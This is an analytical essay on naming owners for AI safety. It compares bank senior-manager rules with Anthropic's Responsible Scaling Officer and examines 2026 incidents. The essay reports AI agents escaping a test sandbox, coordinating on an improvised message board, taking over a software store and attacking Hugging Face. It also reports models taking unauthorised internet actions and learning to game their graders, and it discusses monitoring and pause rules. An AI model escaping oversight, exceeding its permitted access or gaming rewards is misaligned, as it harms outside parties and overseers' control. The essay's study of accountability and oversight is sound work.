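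Regulators have completed few cases against senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. The fine was for his own actions, so the case hardly tested whether the regime can trace a failure through a large organisation. A better test came in 2023, when the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, about £82,000. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts. The authority found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The regulators had already fined TSB nearly £49 million.

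A small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators still find it hard to prove what a manager should have done. The public record doesn't show which. The regime may also have much of its effect before any case arises, by making managers ask what the map lists under their names.

Banks complained about paperwork and slow approvals. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes that aimed to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms would get more time to cover an unexpected departure, fewer appointments would need approval in advance, and more flexible rules would replace the statutory ones for less senior staff. The regulators planned to finalise their first changes in 2026. The proposals kept individual responsibility for senior managers, which suggests that the government objected to the regime's burden and not to its central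 idea.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

The British regime names a person for every important part of a bank. Two studies of the 2008 crisis examined whether banks that gave their chief risk officer more standing came through better.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored about 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, and higher still if that officer was an executive, was among the bank's five best-paid people, and had pay closer to the chief executive's. Pay is a crude measure of influence, but it is harder to fake than a job title. Experienced directors on the board's risk committee and frequent committee meetings also raised the score. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure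 to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a higher return on equity during the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly did not predict better results, and some were associated with worse ones.

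Neither result proves that the officers protected the banks. A cautious board is likely to both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and its bank might have done just as well with a weak officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found over a longer period, 1995 to 2010, that a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk in the next. This makes it less likely that banks only strengthened the post after losing money, but a lasting difference in caution could still explain both the higher scores and the lower risk.

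The studies are still useful because the researchers measured much more than whether the post existed. They support Hopkins's view that reporting lines and pay matter. An AI company that appoints a head of safety under its head of research has a named owner, but not the kind associated with smaller losses at banks. But share returns measure harm to a bank's owners. If a model escapes and attacks another company, much of the harm falls on outsiders, so shareholders may have less reason to want a strong safety officer than a strong risk officer.

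### When answerability improves judgement

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews several decades of experiments. The experimenters typically told some participants they would have to justify their judgements to another person, and compared them with participants who remained anonymous. The accountable participants sometimes thought harder, but in other cases they only became better at defending themselves.

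People tended to think more carefully and critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it. It also helped if they did not know what the audience wanted to hear, and if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was interested in how they had reached the decision. People who knew the audience's opinion tended to move towards it. Those who learned that they would have to explain themselves only after committing themselves put their effort into justifying what they had done.

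Naming the head of evaluations as the responsible person can lead to very different behavior, depending on whom she answers to and when she learns she is responsible. If she knows before the test that an auditor with no stake in the launch will ask how she checked the environment, she has reason to look for mistakes. If she answers only to a chief executive who has announced a release date, she knows he wants the model to pass. If she first hears of her responsibility after the model has escaped, she will probably spend her time collecting evidence that it was not her fault.

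Self-protection can make people favour the status quo, even when that isn't the cautious choice. In 1994 Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to decide whether a drug that would harm some patients and help others should be on the market. Those who had to justify their decisions favoured the status quo more strongly. An owner at an AI company may do the same. If releases go ahead unless somebody stops them, stopping one is the conspicuous act that she will have to defend. The company can make her more careful by requiring her approval for each release, because she will then have to defend giving it.

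Later work has complicated the advice to judge people by their methods and not their results. In a study published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither. Those who answered for either or both made better forecasts than those who answered for neither. People who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, but those who answered for reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge to others.

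The forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right, but a safety owner seldom does. Judging her only by whether a model escapes would reward luck for years. A company could instead judge her by frequent results, such as how many planted mistakes her staff find, and by her reasoning about rare disasters.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a bank's senior manager is its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer oversees the company's voluntary rules for managing the catastrophic risks that may come from scaling, which means training larger and more capable models. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and chief technology officer. The current policy calls the officer "a designated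 member of staff" without naming anyone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the officer six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources, handles reports of violations, and interprets the policy in unclear cases. These duties combine task ownership, authority to stop and answerability, and they go beyond the advisory role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

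The officer shares the decision with the chief executive. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and argues that their benefits justify them. Both review the report and make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. On the most natural reading, either can hold up a release by refusing approval. But the governance rules don't cover disagreements between them or specify who may dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer has less power to block a release than the wording suggests.

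In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the officer's job in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version in use since May 2025, the officer was "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure that the policy was well designed and carried out. The February version made the officer responsible for implementing the policy. Under the old wording, the officer could hardly treat a danger as somebody else's problem just because the policy did not mention it.

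The officer used to have to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk. Since February, Anthropic has promised that "we" will do so. Somebody at the company presumably still has this duty, but outsiders can no longer tell who. The older policy also allowed the officer to limit further training of a model that was only just below a danger threshold. The new list of duties does not mention this power, although the list is not meant to be complete.

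The May 2025 policy required Anthropic to pause if a model in training reached a level of capability that needed stronger security and that security was not ready. An officer who demanded a pause could cite this requirement. In the February policy, the firmest promises depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

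Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, objected that Anthropic's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in a list that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Both can be right, because Anthropic may still choose to stop, even though the officer now has to persuade the chief executive in cases where he could once have cited a rule.

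That persuasion may work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company had put off pre-training, the first stage of building its next generation of models, from November to January, and was moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. The episode shows that Anthropic can stop without a rule forcing it to, but not that the officer could have stopped the work if Amodei had wanted to continue.

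Other changes strengthened the checks around the officer. When Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must now also approve the Risk Report. Since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Some checks became looser. Under the 2025 policy the chief executive and the officer had to share a release decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but now they share it promptly after approving the report. The February version promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but by July the company promised only to seek internal feedback.

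Anthropic's review of the arrangement's first year, published in 2024, found several departures from the company's own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The company judged the risk minimal. Naming an officer had not prevented the lapses, but the company had written rules and someone whose job was to check its conduct against them.

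### Posts at other companies

Few other AI companies have given one person below the chief executive comparable power to approve. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the decision. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils approve the company's response to a dangerous model. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised "risk owners" for particular dangers such as cyberattacks. That approach is closer to the third view than Musk's later remark about fake departments.

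The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) called the committee's job of overseeing risk management "important and challenging" and wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee can have more expertise than one officer and does not disappear when a member resigns. But it meets occasionally, and its members can share the blame for a bad decision, much as the British bankers did. Anthropic's arrangement is easier to investigate because an investigator could begin with two people.

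The EU Code's monitoring executive is meant to have no responsibility for research, so a chief science officer would be an awkward choice for that role, whatever his personal integrity. Anthropic may have given the role to somebody else. Combining the posts does have an advantage, because a chief science officer will usually know what his researchers are training. This is the tension between independence and involvement that Woods described.

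### Objections to a named owner

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, has argued that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these people can take the blame for accidents they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators said she had been watching her phone, but she had not designed the car or decided to test it with only one person on board.

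The engineer who reads the log could easily be treated the same way. If he overlooked one connection on a tired morning, his managers could present the escape as his failure. A company can reduce this danger by naming someone more senior. The British regime applies to people senior enough to change the budget and staffing, and requires only that they take reasonable steps. Thompson's standard for negligent managers supports the same approach. If the company names only junior people, they can be blamed for an accident they had no power to prevent.

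A senior owner may instead fail because she doesn't know what is going on. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, has said that Altman withheld information from the board for years and that its members learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Neither directors nor a safety officer can oversee a release that nobody tells them about. Anthropic tries to address this by giving staff several ways to report a breach of its policy. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and the recipients of a complaint about the officer must include a director. The company also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom may notice if the officer has been misinformed.

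A named owner may also leave. OpenAI's heads of preparedness changed repeatedly, and with each departure the company lost some knowledge of what colleagues had promised the previous head. British banks have to take reasonable steps to make sure a new senior manager gets the information the job requires, and they may use a temporary replacement for a limited period while they seek approval for a permanent one. An AI company could adopt both rules without a regulator. If nobody had replaced the owner after three months, the board would know that the responsibility had lapsed.

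Finally, someone more powerful may overrule or go around the owner. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a 2026 deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he had been telling the truth. This is one side's testimony about one model, in a lawsuit brought by a rival, but it describes how a clear procedure could fail without anyone formally abolishing it. In a blunter case, Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at the bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the bank had dismissed him after he warned that it was growing too fast. HBOS disputed his account.

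No job description can fully protect an owner from her chief executive. A company could require him to send the board any decision to overrule her, in writing, before the release, and to get the board's consent before dismissing her. These measures would not stop a determined chief executive with a compliant board, but they would make it hard for him to claim later that he hadn't known of her objection.

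All four objections also count against making safety depend on one trusted person, however good. A second reviewer who must also approve each release would catch some of the officer's mistakes, but would also block more safe releases. If each reviewer wrongly blocks one safe release in ten, independently of the other, the pair will block 19% of safe releases (1 − 0.9²), and the company will be tempted to replace the stricter one. The second reviewer also adds little if both rely on the same research team's report.

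## What happened at AI companies in 2026 when something went wrong

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission three times. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong and halted some of their work, so these incidents are the closest thing to a direct test of how AI companies handle responsibility for safety. That autumn, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers who had argued for closer work with outside safety groups.

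### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and the other was a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes four times when staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent (a model acting on its own) using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
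| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal software store as a message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software store | They took it offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

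The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were involved until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents doing things they should not have been able to do.

Unlike the eight teams in the invented example, where nobody reads the log, people at OpenAI did look, and on 27 June they correctly worked out where the activity was coming from. The on-call responders looked at a real warning and decided it could wait. Investigating alerts was already their job, so naming an owner for that task would not have changed anything.

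A week later, the software store broke down. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response at the time, although their on-call staff had already found it. Like the infrastructure, network and evaluation teams, these leaders knew only part of the danger. But the leaders and the on-call staff both seem to have worked on incident response, so putting all the relevant people in one function does not guarantee that they will share what they know.

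OpenAI doesn't name an owner of the test environment or say who chose how much access each kind of test should have. It also doesn't say which team saw the signs in May or whom that team told. The on-call staff "advised" letting the test continue, which suggests that somebody else could have stopped it, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

Defenders of embedded safety work expect the people closest to a system to see its dangers first. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). So the security responders seem to have known more about the danger than the researchers did, though the unnamed team that noticed something in May may have included researchers.

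OpenAI missed the warnings in May and June, before it merged safety and research in July, so the merger can't have caused that. The company still had separate safety teams and a head of preparedness at the time. It is unclear whether anyone told them about the warnings.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate only part of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope, and the company could redact information that was not public. They took no payment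 and reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. They did not investigate the staff's conduct, so nobody independent has established who at OpenAI knew what. The Columbia investigators did establish this at NASA, by interviewing its managers.

### Making it easier to stop a test

OpenAI responded by changing how its staff learn of a danger and what they must do next. It is extending its use of monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When a monitor finds something worrying, it should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour, and whoever responds is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

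Under the new rule, the responders would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. INPO recommends the same rule for nuclear plants. NASA's managers did the opposite when they wanted proof of damage before asking for photographs of the space shuttle Columbia.

OpenAI is also building a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers a page. This may address diffusion of responsibility better than naming an owner. When a page goes to safety, security and research staff at once, each may leave it to the others, but the test would still stop if nobody responded. Some harmless tests will stop too, though, and researchers who lose a night's work to a false alarm may press for less sensitive monitors.

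The company also promises to set out which teams must take part in responding to a misbehaving model, and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a test, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests those rights were unclear in July. The published plan assigns these responsibilities to teams rather than named people, and doesn't specify who decides if security staff want to stop a test and research staff do not.

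OpenAI calculates that the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its methods after it knew what to look for, and the next danger may be less familiar.

### Anthropic and its outside testers

Anthropic's incidents began in a test environment run by a partner organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the partner had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' safeguards against hacking to test what they could do, and the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. The open connection is almost the same as the one in the example of the eight teams, except that the people who made the mistake did not work for the company that made the model.

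Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests dated back to April. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. It admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It doesn't name the partner or say which of its staff were supposed to check the partner's work.

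The company had not been neglecting security in general. In early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. The effort combined much of what the two sides want, because specialists could interrupt everyone else and ordinary engineers did a large share of the work.

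But the effort missed tests, particularly those run by outsiders. OpenAI had a similar gap, because its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on its staff's coding agents rather than on research. Both companies were watching everyday use more closely than tests in which they had deliberately removed the models' safeguards. Following the IAEA's advice to compare everyone's responsibilities and look for omissions might have exposed this, if managers had included contractors' work.

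Anthropic had owners for its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Automated monitors checked these tasks for faults, such as ways for a model to earn a reward by cheating, and passed suspicious tasks to human reviewers. By spring 2026 the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so models kept training on faulty tasks. As at OpenAI on 27 June, the warning reached the person responsible for judging it, who judged it wrongly. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which addresses the mistake more directly than appointing another owner would.

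After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and use a live monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes too far. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests, but it does not say how it will check that its partners comply. A partner under pressure to deliver results may be as tempted to skip the pre-test check as any of the eight teams.

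Responsibility for the July incidents is also unsettled. Anthropic calls them a failure of operational security, and also writes that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". The second statement is true in a narrow sense if the fault was in the partner's environment. But under the nuclear industry's principle, a licence holder keeps the prime responsibility whatever its contractors do, and Anthropic chose the partner, removed the safeguards and decided how closely to watch.

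In early August, the UK AI Security Institute, a public body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

### Who stopped the work

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research prototype and models derived from it on 25 July. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, an agent in another training run got past the company's internet controls. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not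 reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

OpenAI did all this after it had put its safety teams under a research executive, which shows that a company organised this way can stop its own research. These events do not settle whether TNW's critics were right that such a team has less leverage to delay a product. The public accounts mostly credit OpenAI as a whole. Altman has the final say on releases, so shelving the model was probably his decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether the safety teams demanded it, recommended it or only supplied the test results.

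OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because its models had just attacked another company, and lawmakers and reporters were watching what it did next. Woods would expect pauses within weeks of a scandal, when safety staff briefly have more influence, whoever they report to. A pause that delayed a popular product in a quiet year would be better evidence that safety staff had kept their influence.

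In February 2026, months before its incidents became public, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was learning to please its graders in undesirable ways. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. These are Anthropic's own accounts of its good conduct, and three days of training is a small loss, but nobody outside was pressing it to stop. After July it also halted outside hacking tests, briefly halted its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

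### The statements of 30 November

In its largest delay, Anthropic postponed its next model's training by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced on 30 November. He said the time would go mainly to protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improving its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Dozens of employees had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were still moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time.

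The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had been public for less than two weeks, rose by more than 10% that day. They had fallen the week before, so investors may have been reacting to other news, but the delay did not push the price down.

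He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods shows why he wants a law. A company that waits alone bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, like a team that spends an hour a day on a log that protects all eight teams. It can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

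Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman wrote that the limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. Landymore sarcastically suggested that somebody should do something about Altman's concern, since Altman runs one of the largest AI companies. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already delayed its own models that autumn. But their call for industry-wide limits left open what OpenAI would do if its rivals refused, whereas Amodei had named a date and a number of weeks.

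Amodei also wants the federal government to have the power to halt dangerous development. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated privately would have made that power very hard to use. Only the Commerce Secretary could have sought an order to stop training, and only from one court in Washington. The government would have had to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear an administration that has been hostile to it, and suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the court as well. A similar argument supports having a second reviewer alongside a named safety officer, since a single person with the power to stop work may be absent, mistaken or unwilling.

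### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When a company asks all its employees to look out for danger, it depends on their willingness to report what they see. Several people at AI companies objected in 2026, and most of those who became publicly known had already left or left soon after.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published his criticisms in The Atlantic after resigning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research after his resignation, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. By then many employees had signed a letter calling for a slower pace, including 394 at OpenAI. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, because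 a company can't easily fire them all.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by people, and Wang had helped run the programme that sets out OpenAI's arguments for its models' safety.

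After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

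The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They deny leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni write that their jobs required close contact with outside experts, and that the company was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Wang writes that she had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She also writes that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

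The Journal also reported that security staff asked all three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry, was the source of the leak, which he denies. Korbak had messaged him on Signal, and some of the three had set their messages with him to disappear. OpenAI had not approved Signal, though it said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access itself.

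Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, partly because OpenAI gave people different reasons but dismissed them in simultaneous meetings. The timing also fits OpenAI's account, since a company that suspects several people in one leak might well dismiss them together. Outsiders can't tell which account is right while OpenAI withholds its evidence, and the researchers may not know everything the company found.

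METR's access caused friction inside OpenAI. Korbak worried that METR would see too little, while Mia Glaese wanted to make sure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, according to OpenAI. Both concerns are reasonable. But Glaese was in charge of both research and safety, in the post that the July merger created, so she was responsible for protecting research secrets and for the safety work that outsiders were there to check.

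### What it costs to object

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI was right to make them. Those employees don't know what the three did, so they can't be sure they aren't doing it too. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang warned on X that staff who did so "could be next, without being told why". Both have an interest in the matter, and nobody seems to have surveyed the staff who stayed.

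Modest fear could do a lot of harm. Suppose eight people know about a danger and each would report it 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 94%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to about 34%. It would probably fall further in practice, because a dismissal they have all heard about gives all eight the same reason to keep quiet.

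Companies can reduce the fear by writing clearer rules. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic has done something like this in a deal that gives METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic employees should share information with METR staff, except in listed categories such as model designs. With that list, a researcher can tell whether a message is allowed before she sends it. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Mint reports that OpenAI also ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and that METR said the company redacted some of the pilot's findings.

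Both companies let employees report breaches of their safety policies, and in its 2025 policy Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company, but dropped them in 2024 after reporters revealed them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give regular updates to anyone who uses it. The act doesn't protect messages to an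 outside researcher or a journalist, so it would have been little help to Korbak and Balesni if their messages to Greenblatt were the issue.

The act covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Members of a separate safety team are clearly covered. If a company makes safety every engineer's job, an engineer could argue that she is covered too, but her employer could reply that she was hired to improve the product. The finance analyst who sees a strange address in the log is probably not covered. He would have to rely on general laws, such as California's protection for any employee who reports what he reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, but many dangerous things that an AI company might do are legal.

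In August 2026, the European Union extended its whistleblower protection to cover breaches of the AI Act. It protects people, including contractors, who report what they learned through their work, whether or not safety is part of their job. It therefore suits companies where safety is everyone's job better than the Californian rule does. But staff in San Francisco may find it hard to use. Legal protection also usually means compensation long after a dismissal, which may not reassure someone deciding whether to report a problem.

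### No company tried both arrangements

These events are less informative than an experiment, because no company ran a separate safety team in one half of its business and embedded safety work in the other. The closest comparison is OpenAI before and after it began to reorganise. Its responders let the test continue on 27 June, before the merger, and began stopping tests within hours on 19 July, after the reorganisation had begun. But the July alert concerned a more advanced intrusion, and Hugging Face had announced its attack three days before. By September, when OpenAI stopped another run and paused its most capable models, it also had new monitors and new rules, and was under scrutiny from the whole industry. With so many other changes, we can't tell whether the new reporting lines helped, hurt or made no difference.

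Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is no easier. Anthropic had a named officer for catastrophic risks and a security team that could interrupt research, and its models still reached real computers. But a contractor had left that access open, while OpenAI's models had to break out. The difference may reflect the models, the tests or luck as much as how each company assigns responsibility.

Which incidents become public also depends on whether companies look for them. Anthropic found its three cases in July because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records. If it had not searched, its safety arrangement would have looked better than OpenAI's. A company that has reported no escapes may have good safety staff, or it may never have checked.
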